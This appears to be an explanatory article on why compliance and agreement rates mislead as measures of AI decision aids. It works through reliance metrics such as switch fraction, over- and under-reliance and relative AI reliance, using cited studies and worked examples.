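# Why compliance with AI recommendations is a misleading measure of success

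## AI decision aids and how their success is usually measured

An AI decision aid is a system that recommends an answer or an action to a person, who makes the final decision. Hospitals use them to suggest diagnoses and to warn about risky prescriptions, banks use them to assess loan applications, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. An organisation that pays for a decision aid wants to know whether it helps. The figures it can get most easily are how often people follow the recommendations and how much they say they trust the system.

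A clinician sees a patient with chest pain, and the hospital's software lists a blood clot in the lung as the most likely diagnosis. When the clinician clicks "accept", a dashboard in the quality office adds one to its count of recommendations followed, although nobody has yet checked whether the patient has a clot. At the end of the month, somebody will present that count as evidence that the software works.

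The click is compliance, which means making the final decision that the AI recommended. If the clinician had settled on pneumonia, that would have been an override, a final decision that differs from the recommendation. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendations, so 90 matches in 100 cases give a rate of 90%. None of these terms describes the clinician's reasoning. The dashboard would show the same thing whether the clinician suspected a clot before looking at the screen, dropped a different diagnosis because of the recommendation, or was busy and wanted to close the window.

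Researchers distinguish reliance, the behaviour of acting on AI advice, from trust, which is an attitude. Self-reported trust is a person's score on a questionnaire about that attitude. Trust and reliance often go together, but *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with machines, gives reasons why they may not. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, whatever they think of the machine.

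A person can comply with wrong advice and trust a bad system. To detect this, an evaluator needs the ground truth, the correct answer against which to score a recommendation or a decision. For the patient with chest pain, it might be the result of a CT scan. Decision quality is how good the final decisions are, usually measured as the share that are correct. With the ground truth, the evaluator can also separate compliance with right advice from compliance with wrong advice. Following the AI when it is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

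*Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* (2020) describes alerts that prompted emergency staff to consider palliative care or social work for seriously ill patients. For the first four weeks after launch, the research team measured compliance by tracking how often a consultation followed each alert. One type of alert appeared 106 times to emergency providers, and a consultation followed in 37.7% of cases. When clinicians did not follow the recommendation, the team sensibly asked them why.

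Academic studies usually measure decision quality better than this, because researchers can choose cases whose answers they already know. Lai, Chen, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed the experiments published up to then and found that accuracy was the most common measure of task performance. For how people responded to the AI, the survey lists fifteen papers that counted agreement with its suggestions or acceptance of them, and another fifteen entries for self-reported trust (some papers used both). It lists only four that measured over-reliance and three that measured under-reliance.

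### Two ways to run the experiment

In most recent experiments, the person answers first, then sees the AI's recommendation and may revise. The alternative is to show the recommendation from the start, so the person answers only once. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or appropriate reliance directly. Twenty used the answer-first design and four showed the recommendation from the start; some did both.

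The answer-first design is popular because it records what the person would have said alone. Without that record, a final answer that matches the AI's advice could mean that the advice changed the person's mind or that the person already agreed with it. A researcher who shows the advice from the start can still estimate its influence, but only by comparing people who saw it with a group that worked without AI.

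Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's makes an experiment less realistic. Lai and colleagues pointed out that AI systems usually present a prediction for the user to accept or reject, and that committing to an answer first pushes people to think harder about the case. Answer-first experiments may therefore understate how readily people follow AI recommendations at work. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) added a condition in which some participants had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its prediction. They regarded this as a stricter test of trust, since participants could not judge whether the AI's answer looked right.

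### Measuring how far advice moves people

If people give an initial answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can also measure the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which people change to the AI's answer. A radiologist who at first disagrees with the AI on 20 of 100 scans and then adopts its answer on 12 of them has a switch fraction of 60%. If the radiologist also keeps the 80 answers that already matched, the agreement rate is 92%, even though 80 of those 92 matches existed before the radiologist saw the AI's advice.

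That is why He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, reported both figures and measured appropriate reliance only in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. They reasoned that when both start with the same answer, the outcome doesn't clearly show reliance. Comparing studies also requires checking the denominator, which can differ even within a paper. Raees and Papangelis define the switch fraction in their main text as a share of all decisions, which would make the radiologist's figure 12%, but in their appendix as a share of initial disagreements, which gives 60%.

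Counting only disagreements also leaves fewer cases to analyse. *Why not both?* (2023) compared different ways of displaying the AI's uncertainty. When participants were unsure and the model was confident, they switched in 89% of trials with one display and 60% with another. But when the analysis included only trials that began with a disagreement, it detected no significant differences.

For numerical estimates the usual measure is weight of advice, the distance a person moves divided by the distance they could have moved:

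weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A valuer who first prices a house at $300,000, sees an AI estimate of $400,000 and settles on $350,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it entirely. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis prints the fraction upside down, which would give the valuer a 2.)

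Both measures capture influence better than the agreement rate does, but neither measures correctness. If the house then sells for $310,000, the valuer's first estimate was off by $10,000 and the revised one by $40,000, but the weight of advice is 0.5 whatever the sale price.

### How following the advice became the goal

Older research on automation treated both over-reliance and underuse as failures, rather than aiming for more use. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They called it "abuse" when managers and designers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance.

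In their account, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers make them more likely by setting an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a condition, and an alarm catches 9 of them but also goes off for 5% of the healthy ones. It will sound about 59 times, and about 50 of those alarms will be false. Staff who override most of them will mostly be right, but the habit may lead them to miss some of the nine real cases.

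Lee and See gathered examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. Pilots left an autopilot in control as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See made appropriate reliance the goal, and their first recommendation to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Studies of websites supported this advice, having found that trust often depended on surface features, such as cool colours or a formal photograph, with no obvious link to what the system could do.

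Research on forecasting has also added to the pressure for more compliance. Statistical models have beaten human judges for decades, yet people still prefer the judges. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies to find out why. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each one. Others made the 15 forecasts themselves, others did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

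People who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it err, chose it less often than people who had not. They did so even though the model was more accurate. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error in the task about business students and 90–97% more in a second task about airline passengers. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both forecasters saw the model outperform the human, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose the model. Seeing a human make mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the human.

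This is good evidence that people abandon useful algorithms too quickly. It is also a good argument for compliance in the setting that Dietvorst and colleagues built, since participants in every condition would have been better off using the model. But in the business-school studies, participants made one choice for all ten forecasts, so they couldn't accept the model's forecast for one student and reject it for the next. The clinician with the chest-pain patient can decide patient by patient, and the best policy may be to follow the software for some patients and override it for others.

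In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues called algorithm aversion a major challenge for any organisation that wants accurate forecasts. They cited a survey of 240 firms in which those that used algorithms made fewer forecasting errors. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) observed in *Algorithm appreciation* that business writers were soon telling managers how to overcome the aversion. Logg and colleagues disputed how general it was, and reported that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment.

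Prescribing alerts, which warn doctors of problems such as allergies or drug interactions, raised a similar worry in hospitals. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), decision support has cut medication errors in hospital wards by as much as 81%, but override rates that can exceed 90% offset the benefit. Clinicians who see too many useless alerts start dismissing them by reflex, including the ones that matter.

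*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review, found override rates as high as 96.2%, but for some types of alert nearly all the overrides were appropriate. Clinicians tended to be right when they dismissed warnings about duplicate drugs or drug allergies, and were right much less often with warnings about drug interactions or kidney function. Inappropriate overrides were associated with a higher risk of harm from the drugs. A single override rate for the whole hospital would combine appropriate and inappropriate overrides, and a campaign to halve it could make prescribing worse for some alerts and better for others.

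### Cheap, quick and free of ground truth

Compliance is easy to measure because the software records it automatically. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* (2023) used 46,212 medication alerts from the usage history of a system in Saudi Arabia and reported that physicians accepted 78% of them in the emergency room, 74% on the wards and 71% in outpatient clinics. A comparable figure for decision quality would have required experts to review a large sample of those prescriptions by hand. A trust questionnaire takes a little more effort than a log query, but it needs only a few minutes of users' time.

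Agreement is also quicker to measure than outcomes. In the Dietvorst experiment, the definition of success for business students included promotions and raises two years after graduation. An admissions office using that definition could calculate its agreement rate on the afternoon it made its decisions, but it would have to wait years to score them, and it would never learn how the applicants it rejected would have done.

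Compliance rates do have legitimate uses. Advice that everyone ignores cannot improve anybody's decisions, so a very low rate is a sign that something needs attention, though the fault may lie with either the advice or the users. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (2025) describes a planned test of an alert that uses machine learning to flag patients at risk of an opioid overdose. The researchers will use health records to calculate the percentage of alerts that end in an accepted order for naloxone, the drug that reverses an overdose. They reasonably classify this percentage as a measure of "adoption" and list "appropriateness" separately.

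Adoption of an AI decision aid can be a misleading measure of its benefit. In an early experiment, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), participants tried to detect deception in written texts with help from a model. Lai and Tan measured trust as the share of the model's predictions that participants accepted. Highlighting words in the text raised that share. Highlighting random words also raised it, even though this gave participants no information about whether the model was right.

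Accuracy tended to rise along with acceptance in that experiment, so an evaluator who looked only at acceptance would have reached the right conclusion. But Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the model was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so almost anything that made people defer to the model would have improved their results. The additions to the display had raised acceptance of the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. With a weaker model or more expert users, the same rise in acceptance could have accompanied worse decisions. The evidence must therefore show when a rise in compliance or self-reported trust means that decisions have improved, and what else an evaluator must measure to find out.

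## The arithmetic linking agreement to decision quality

An agreement rate and an accuracy rate have one ingredient in common, which is how often people follow advice that is right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, started from this overlap to work out how much an agreement rate can reveal about accuracy. They considered binary decisions, such as granting or refusing a loan, in which the person sees the AI's recommendation from the start. Each decision then has one of four outcomes. The person can follow a right recommendation (correct adherence), follow a wrong one (wrong adherence), override a wrong one (correct override) or override a right one (wrong override). As shares of all decisions, these add up as follows:

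agreement rate = correct adherence + wrong adherence

final accuracy = correct adherence + correct overrides

AI accuracy = correct adherence + wrong overrides

Subtracting the third line from the second gives a more useful equation:

final accuracy = AI accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

People improve on the AI only if they make more correct overrides than wrong ones. The agreement rate gives the total number of overrides but not how many were correct.

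### What a given agreement rate allows

In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI makes ten recommendations, and seven are right. A person follows seven and overrides three, so the agreement rate is 70%. If the three overrides correct the AI's three mistakes, all ten final decisions are right. If only two do, eight are right, because the person accepts one mistake and overrides one right recommendation. With one correct override, six are right. With none, only four are right, because the person accepts all three mistakes and overrides three right recommendations. The agreement rate is 70% in every case, but accuracy ranges from 40% to 100%.

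For a large number of decisions, write A for the agreement rate and p for the AI's accuracy, both as fractions. Schoeffer and colleagues give the attainable range in three pieces, which fit into one line (the vertical bars mean the size of a number, ignoring any minus sign):

|A + p − 1| ≤ final accuracy ≤ 1 − |A − p|

Suppose the same AI, right 70% of the time, now has an agreement rate of 90%. Final accuracy must be between 60% and 80%, because people override only one recommendation in ten and so can move accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. They also accept at least two thirds of the AI's mistakes. The table gives the range for other agreement rates with this AI. Its last column shows the expected accuracy of someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong and in effect follows it at random.

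| Agreement rate | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy | Expected accuracy when following at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| 40% | 10% | 70% | 46% |
| 70% | 40% | 100% | 58% |
| 90% | 60% | 80% | 66% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A low enough agreement rate shows that a team is doing worse than the AI would alone. If an AI is right 90% of the time, it makes 10 mistakes in 100 recommendations, so anyone who overrides more than 20 must be making more wrong overrides than correct ones. In general, if the AI's accuracy is p, the team does worse than the AI alone whenever agreement is below 2p − 100%. This threshold is 80% for an AI that is right 90% of the time and 40% for one that is right 70% of the time. An evaluator who knows the AI's accuracy can apply this test without scoring any final decisions.

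But where the law requires a person to make the decision, the relevant comparison may be with that person working unaided, not with the AI alone. If the AI is 90% accurate and the person agrees with it 75% of the time, final accuracy can't exceed 85%. That is worse than the AI alone, but it could still be a large improvement for someone who would have managed 60% unaided.

Real human-AI teams with nearly the same agreement rate can differ widely in accuracy. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts from seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered first and then saw an AI's answer. In one, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, and their final answers matched a simulated AI's in 71% of decisions. In another, orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays and matched a real AI's answers in 72%. The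 two AIs were similarly accurate, at 80% and 78%, but the radiologists finished at 77%, three points below their AI, while the orthopaedists finished at 88%, ten points above theirs. The difference came from the overrides. The radiologists made 203 correct overrides and 249 wrong ones, while the orthopaedists made 55 correct and 25 wrong. The X-ray study had only 288 decisions, so it is weak evidence about orthopaedists in general.

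Campagner and colleagues also proved that a team needs to meet two conditions to beat both of its members, assuming that people keep their first answer whenever the AI agrees with it. When people keep their own answer despite the AI's disagreement, the AI must be wrong more often than right. When they switch to the AI's answer, their first answer must have been wrong more often than right. Four of the seven teams met only the second condition. Switching made them more accurate, but they rejected the AI's answer too often when it was right, and all four were less accurate than the AI alone.

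### Agreement without influence

People can also agree with advice they have never read. Suppose a person answers binary questions correctly 75% of the time, an AI does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of cases. Both are wrong in 0.25 × 0.20 = 5%, and they agree in those cases too, because a binary question has only one wrong answer. The agreement rate is therefore 65%, even if the person never sees the AI's advice.

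That baseline depends on how much their errors overlap. It could be as high as 95% if the person and the AI find the same cases hard, and it falls to 55% if they never err on the same case. It also rises with the person's accuracy. If someone who is right 90% of the time takes over, and errors are independent, the agreement rate rises from 65% to 74% even though nobody is reading the advice. A hospital that hired better doctors might well mistake this rise for greater acceptance of the AI.

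In experiments, most agreement between people and AI would have occurred without the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In 21% of all cases the AI disagreed with the person and was right, and people then adopted its answer 34% of the time. In another 13% it disagreed and was wrong, and people adopted its answer 20% of the time. Those averages imply that in 100 decisions the advice changed about ten answers, while about 66 others matched the AI's anyway. To exclude such matches, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures reliance only where the person's own answer and the AI's differ, as do He, Kuiper and Gadiraju.

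### The formal case for compliance

None of this makes compliance a bad goal. Suppose that a person cannot tell right advice from wrong. Such a person follows the same share, A, of the right recommendations and of the wrong ones, and Schoeffer and colleagues show that the expected accuracy is

Ap + (1 − A)(1 − p)

The first term counts the right recommendations the person follows, and the second counts the wrong ones they override. The expression simplifies to (1 − p) + (2p − 1)A, which rises with A whenever p exceeds one half. Every extra ten points of agreement add four points of accuracy if the AI is right 70% of the time, and eight if it is right 90% of the time. This person does best by following every recommendation, which yields exactly the AI's accuracy.

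Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, reached a harsher conclusion about the expert systems of the 1980s because they also counted the time users spend weighing advice. In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the unaided user 60%. The user considers each recommendation and accepts half of them at random. This leaves less time for the problems where the user rejects the advice, so accuracy on those falls to 40%. Overall accuracy is therefore 55%, which is worse than if the user had always accepted the advice or never looked at it.

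An obvious objection is that people are more likely to accept good advice than bad. Lehner and colleagues replied that nobody should assume this without strong reasons, since it would mean that the weaker problem-solver could judge the stronger one's answer before attempting the problem. That reply is fair for users who haven't thought about the case, but less convincing for those who have. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a person who never reads its advice is right 75% of the time. That person agrees with 75% of the AI's right recommendations and only 25% of its wrong ones, for an overall agreement rate of 65%. Someone who followed the same AI at random, with the same agreement rate, would be right only 59% of the time.

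Even so, the argument for compliance can hold when the person knows something about the case. The person who is right 75% of the time and the AI that is right 80% of the time disagree in 35 of every 100 cases. The AI is right in 20 of those and the person in 15. Unless the person can tell when the AI is right, the best policy is to follow it every time, which gives 80% accuracy. Sorting the disagreements perfectly would give 95%. In the averages from Berger and colleagues, people would have gained about eight points over working alone by always following the AI, but they gained only four or five. They were bad at telling right advice from wrong and also too stubborn, and more compliance would have helped with the second problem.

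The argument holds only if the AI is more accurate than the person. In one of those ten datasets, on book reviews, people working alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so always following the AI would have made them less accurate. The argument also weakens as people get better at telling good advice from bad. If Lehner's user follows 70% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises from 55% to 66%, still below the 70% they would get by accepting everything. But in another hypothetical case from Lehner and colleagues, the aid was right only 55% of the time and the user followed 90% of its right advice and 10% of its wrong advice. Together they reached 68%, better than either alone.

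When an AI is very accurate, the agreement rate is a good measure of decision quality. Final accuracy and the agreement rate differ by correct overrides minus wrong adherence, and neither can be larger than the AI's error rate. If an AI is right 99% of the time, an agreement rate of 95% means that final accuracy is between 94 and 96%. An evaluator who relies on agreement in this way has to know that the AI is that accurate on the cases at hand. The method also fails if whatever raises agreement lowers the AI's accuracy, which is a risk when developers use agreement as the reward for training a model.

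### Why accuracy alone is incomplete

The same formula means that accuracy can rise just because people follow more advice, with no improvement in their judgment. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an experiment with an AI that is right 70% of the time. People start at 50% agreement and 50% accuracy. One type of explanation lowers agreement to 30% and another raises it to 90%. Both raise accuracy to 60%, so they would look equally effective in a study that reported only accuracy.

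In ten decisions, people with the first explanation catch all three of the AI's mistakes but also override four right recommendations. People with the second catch no mistakes and override one right recommendation. Suppose that an update cut the AI's accuracy to 50%, and that each group kept following the same shares of right and wrong advice. The first group's accuracy would rise to 71% and the second's would fall to 43%. If the person is there to catch errors, only the first group is doing the job, though it also overrides more than half of the AI's right recommendations.

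Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a real case of accuracy rising in this way. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately, and some saw written explanations. The AI was right in 75% of cases whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement between them was no reason to trust it more. Participants still followed it more when they could see the sources agree. The written explanations improved accuracy, but they also made people follow more advice whether it was right or wrong. With a 75% accurate AI, ten extra percentage points of such indiscriminate agreement with it would raise accuracy by five points.

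A team can also beat the AI by luck. If the person in the ten-decision example chooses at random which seven recommendations to follow, the team has an 18.3% chance of beating the AI. Over 100 decisions, if the AI is right 60% of the time and the person follows a random 95% of its recommendations, the chance is about 31%. Researchers running a small study could easily conclude that such a person improved on the AI's decisions.

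Guo and colleagues separate the two sources of error by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often in disagreements but picks the best occasions to do so. People's shortfall against this ideal is "discrimination loss", which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. "Reliance loss" is what the ideal decision-maker loses by being held to that rate of following. They applied this method to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers had suspected that the problem was participants following the AI too often. Participants did follow it too often, but this caused very little loss. Nearly all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so correcting the overall rate, in either direction, would have left most of the errors in place.

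For binary decisions, an evaluator can get a simpler breakdown from three figures: the agreement rate, the AI's accuracy and the final accuracy. Adding the three, subtracting 100% and halving the result gives the rate of correct adherence, and the other outcomes follow by subtraction. This method doesn't work with more than two possible answers, because someone who rejects a wrong recommendation may choose a different wrong answer.

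### How well people discriminate

Schoeffer and colleagues applied this breakdown to published experiments. In one, the AI was right 67.4% of the time. Participants given static explanations agreed with it 85.9% of the time and made the correct decision 61.5% of the time. Someone who agreed with the AI equally often, but at random, would expect to be correct 62.5% of the time. The participants had followed 85% of the right recommendations and 87% of the wrong ones. In another experiment, the AI was right only 57.1% of the time, and participants without explanations agreed with it only 59.6% of the time. They followed 67% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, and were correct 59.5% of the time, slightly more often than the AI.

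Measures such as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance build on the same distinction between responses to right and wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that task difficulty or participants' backgrounds may explain why one group could tell right advice from wrong and the other could not. Their equations can show how much this ability improves decisions, but researchers have to observe people receiving both kinds of advice to find out who has it.

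## Measures of appropriate reliance

Suppose two doctors, Anna and Ben, look for fractures on the same 100 X-rays. They answer each one alone, then see the AI's answer and may switch to it. Each doctor's first answer and the AI's answer are both right in 60 cases and both wrong in 10. Only the AI is right in 20 cases, and only the doctor is right in the remaining 10. The AI is therefore right 80% of the time, and each doctor alone is right 70% of the time.

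Neither doctor changes an answer that the AI agrees with. In the 20 cases where only the AI is right, Anna switches to its answer 15 times and Ben 9 times. In the 10 cases where only the doctor is right, Anna switches twice and Ben 8 times. Both doctors switch 17 times and agree with the AI from the start in 70 cases, so both end up agreeing with it 87% of the time. But Anna's final accuracy is 83% (60 + 15 + 8) and Ben's is 71% (60 + 9 + 2). A doctor who always complied would be right 80% of the time.

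An agreement rate of 87% with this AI is compatible with any accuracy from 67% to 93%, so an evaluator with only that figure can't tell which doctor is more accurate. The switch fraction doesn't help either, since both doctors switch in 17 of their 30 disagreements with the AI. The evaluator has to count switches to right answers separately from switches to wrong ones.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

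The simplest way to do this is to score how people respond to the AI's right and wrong recommendations, whatever they thought beforehand:

over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations

under-reliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

The AI makes 20 mistakes. Anna's final answers match 12 of them (the 10 she made independently and the 2 she switched to), so her over-reliance rate is 60%. Ben's is 90%. Anna rejects 5 of the AI's 80 correct recommendations and Ben rejects 11, so their under-reliance rates are about 6% and 14%.

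Anna scores better than Ben on these rates, as she should, and nobody has to record a first answer to calculate them. They are therefore practical in workplaces where staff see the recommendation from the start, as long as somebody can establish the ground truth. But, like the agreement rate, they count coincidental agreement as reliance. A doctor with the same first answers who never looked at the AI's recommendations would have an over-reliance rate of 50%.

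Another measure avoids this by counting accuracy only in cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. Anna is right in 23 of her 30 disagreements, or 77%, and Ben in 11, or 37%. The colleague who always complies scores 67%. A doctor who switched in 12 of the 20 cases where the AI was right and 2 of the 10 where it was wrong would also score 67%. A single score therefore doesn't show whether someone needs to accept more good advice, like this doctor, or reject more bad advice, like the colleague.

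### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed using two numbers instead. (They had outlined the idea a year earlier in a workshop paper, *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022).) Both numbers use only cases in which exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, started with the right answer:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

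relative self-reliance = refusals to switch ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Anna's relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Ben's figures are 45% and 20%.

| Measure | Anna | Ben | Always complies | Never switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 87% | 87% | 100% | 70% |
| Final accuracy | 83% | 71% | 80% | 70% |
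| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Under-reliance rate | 6% | 14% | 0% | 25% |
| Accuracy when they first disagreed | 77% | 37% | 67% | 33% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 45% | 100% | 0% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% |

Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases of initial agreement for the same reason as He, Kuiper and Gadiraju. They also give an ethical reason for recording the first answer, which is that it matters whether wrong advice led a person to abandon a right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. Medical researchers had already been counting cases of the first kind. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites a 2012 review that proposed measuring automation bias by "negative consultations", in which wrong output leads someone to abandon a right answer.

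To test the two measures, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their AI was 86% accurate overall, but they chose each participant's 16 reviews so that it would be wrong on half of them, because otherwise there would have been too few mistakes to study. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the other also saw which words had influenced it. Highlighting these words raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance did not change significantly; it was 72% without the highlighting and 69% with it.

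Participants without explanations switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time, so they were almost equally likely to switch in either case. This suggests that they could not recognise wrong advice, although the researchers took their 72% rate of refusing it as a sign that they could. In a binary task, the two measures add up to about 100% for anyone who switches at random, however often they switch. The sum was 101% without highlighting and 108% with it, compared with 155% for Anna. A high relative self-reliance on its own may just mean that someone rarely switches, whether the advice is right or wrong.

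The same experiment included a four-question trust survey. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to switch to its advice more often, both when it was right (higher relative AI reliance) and when it was wrong (lower relative self-reliance), although both associations were weak. The highlighted words had no detectable effect on trust, so an evaluator who relied on the survey would have missed the change in behaviour.

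The pair can also express the condition for beating the AI alone, that correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. If people keep every answer that the AI agrees with, it becomes:

relative self-reliance × cases where only the person is right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases where only the AI is right

Anna makes 8 correct overrides and 5 wrong ones, so she finishes three points above the AI. Ben makes 2 correct overrides and 11 wrong ones, so he finishes nine points below it. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as any pair of values that makes the team more accurate than either member alone. Anna meets that standard, but Ben and the colleague who always complies do not.

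Whether a person meets this standard depends on the cases as well as the person. Suppose Anna keeps the same two rates but works with a better AI that is right 90% of the time. The AI alone is now right in 25 cases, and Anna alone in 5. She would finish at about 88%, better than before but below the AI, so her reliance would no longer count as appropriate even though her ability to tell right advice from wrong had not changed.

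When a question has three or more possible answers, a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong, and Schemmer's two measures leave those cases out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) used the measures in a study where 46 participants decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The AI's advice came from a model trained on balanced data or from one trained on too many dengue cases, and the study found that the unbalanced data disrupted appropriate reliance. But if a participant chose a cold, the AI advised dengue and the patient had influenza, neither measure would record whether the participant switched.

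### Three views of the same decision

In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis sorted 22 experiments by how they measured appropriate reliance. Ten took what they call the traditional view, which scores the final decision against the AI's correctness and ignores the first answer. Ten took Schemmer's view. The other two took the dominance view, which comes from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) and measures whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

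The table lists the labels that the same decision gets under each view, following Raees and Papangelis. It omits the rare cases in which people change their answer even though the AI gave the same one.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer's view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
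| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

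Readers comparing papers can misunderstand "over-reliance" because its meaning varies. In the dominance view, a doctor who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's correct one shows "beneficial over-reliance", but most researchers use "over-reliance" only for following wrong advice.

The dominance view summarises the effects of disagreement as two odds ratios. The automation bias ratio is the odds of switching to wrong advice divided by the odds of correctly refusing it, with both odds calculated over all cases. Anna switches to wrong advice in 2 cases out of 100 and refuses it in 8, so her ratio is (2/98) ÷ (8/92), or 0.23. Ben's is 4.3. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), an automation bias ratio above 1 means that the AI encourages people to accept its wrong answers. The other ratio is the odds of rejecting right advice divided by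 the odds of accepting it, which is 0.30 for Anna and 1.25 for Ben. The two ratios use the same four counts as Schemmer's pair and would rank any two people in the same order on the same cases.

Some of the same researchers have since proposed a single score for appropriate reliance in *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026). The score is the share of all cases in which people rightly switch to the AI's answer, rightly reject it, or end up right after both they and the AI were wrong at first. It also includes cases in which people become more confident when a right AI agrees with them, or less confident when a wrong one does. Across six diagnostic studies with more than 300 medical professionals, the score averaged 0.28, which the paper classes as "poor".

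That label may be too harsh. If Anna had resolved all 30 disagreements correctly, her accuracy would have been 90%, the highest possible without correcting a mistake she shared with the AI. But if her confidence had never changed, her score would have been 0.30, at the bottom of the "fair" band. A doctor who was already certain and right gets no credit for agreeing with a correct AI, because her confidence can't rise. The score partly measures how often the person and the AI disagree, so a low value may reflect easy cases.

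The counts behind the score are more informative. In those six studies, clinicians kept their own answer in about 72% of disagreements. Failing to take correct advice was a bigger problem than accepting wrong advice in every study except the one on spinal X-rays. Over-reliance is therefore not the only danger, though researchers are somewhat inclined to treat it that way. Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of their 22 experiments reported over-reliance rates and only 8 reported under-reliance rates.

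### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Researchers disagree about whether always complying can be appropriate. Raees and Papangelis say it is not, even with a highly accurate system, because the user is merely complying. Schemmer and colleagues describe an opposing view from automation research that a person who is right 50% of the time should rely on a machine that is right 99% of the time. The second view is more convincing if the aim is good decisions.

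Guo and colleagues propose settling the question for a given set of cases by asking what an ideal decision-maker would do with the available information. They treat the person's first answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations, and the final decision as a choice between them. A person's reliance level is then their switch fraction, which is 57% for both Anna and Ben.

The framework then needs two reference points. The rational baseline is the better of two results, one from always following the AI and the other from always following the person. In the fracture example, it is 80%. The rational benchmark is the result an ideal decision-maker would get by looking at each case, including the image, both answers and any explanation, and picking the answer more likely to be right.

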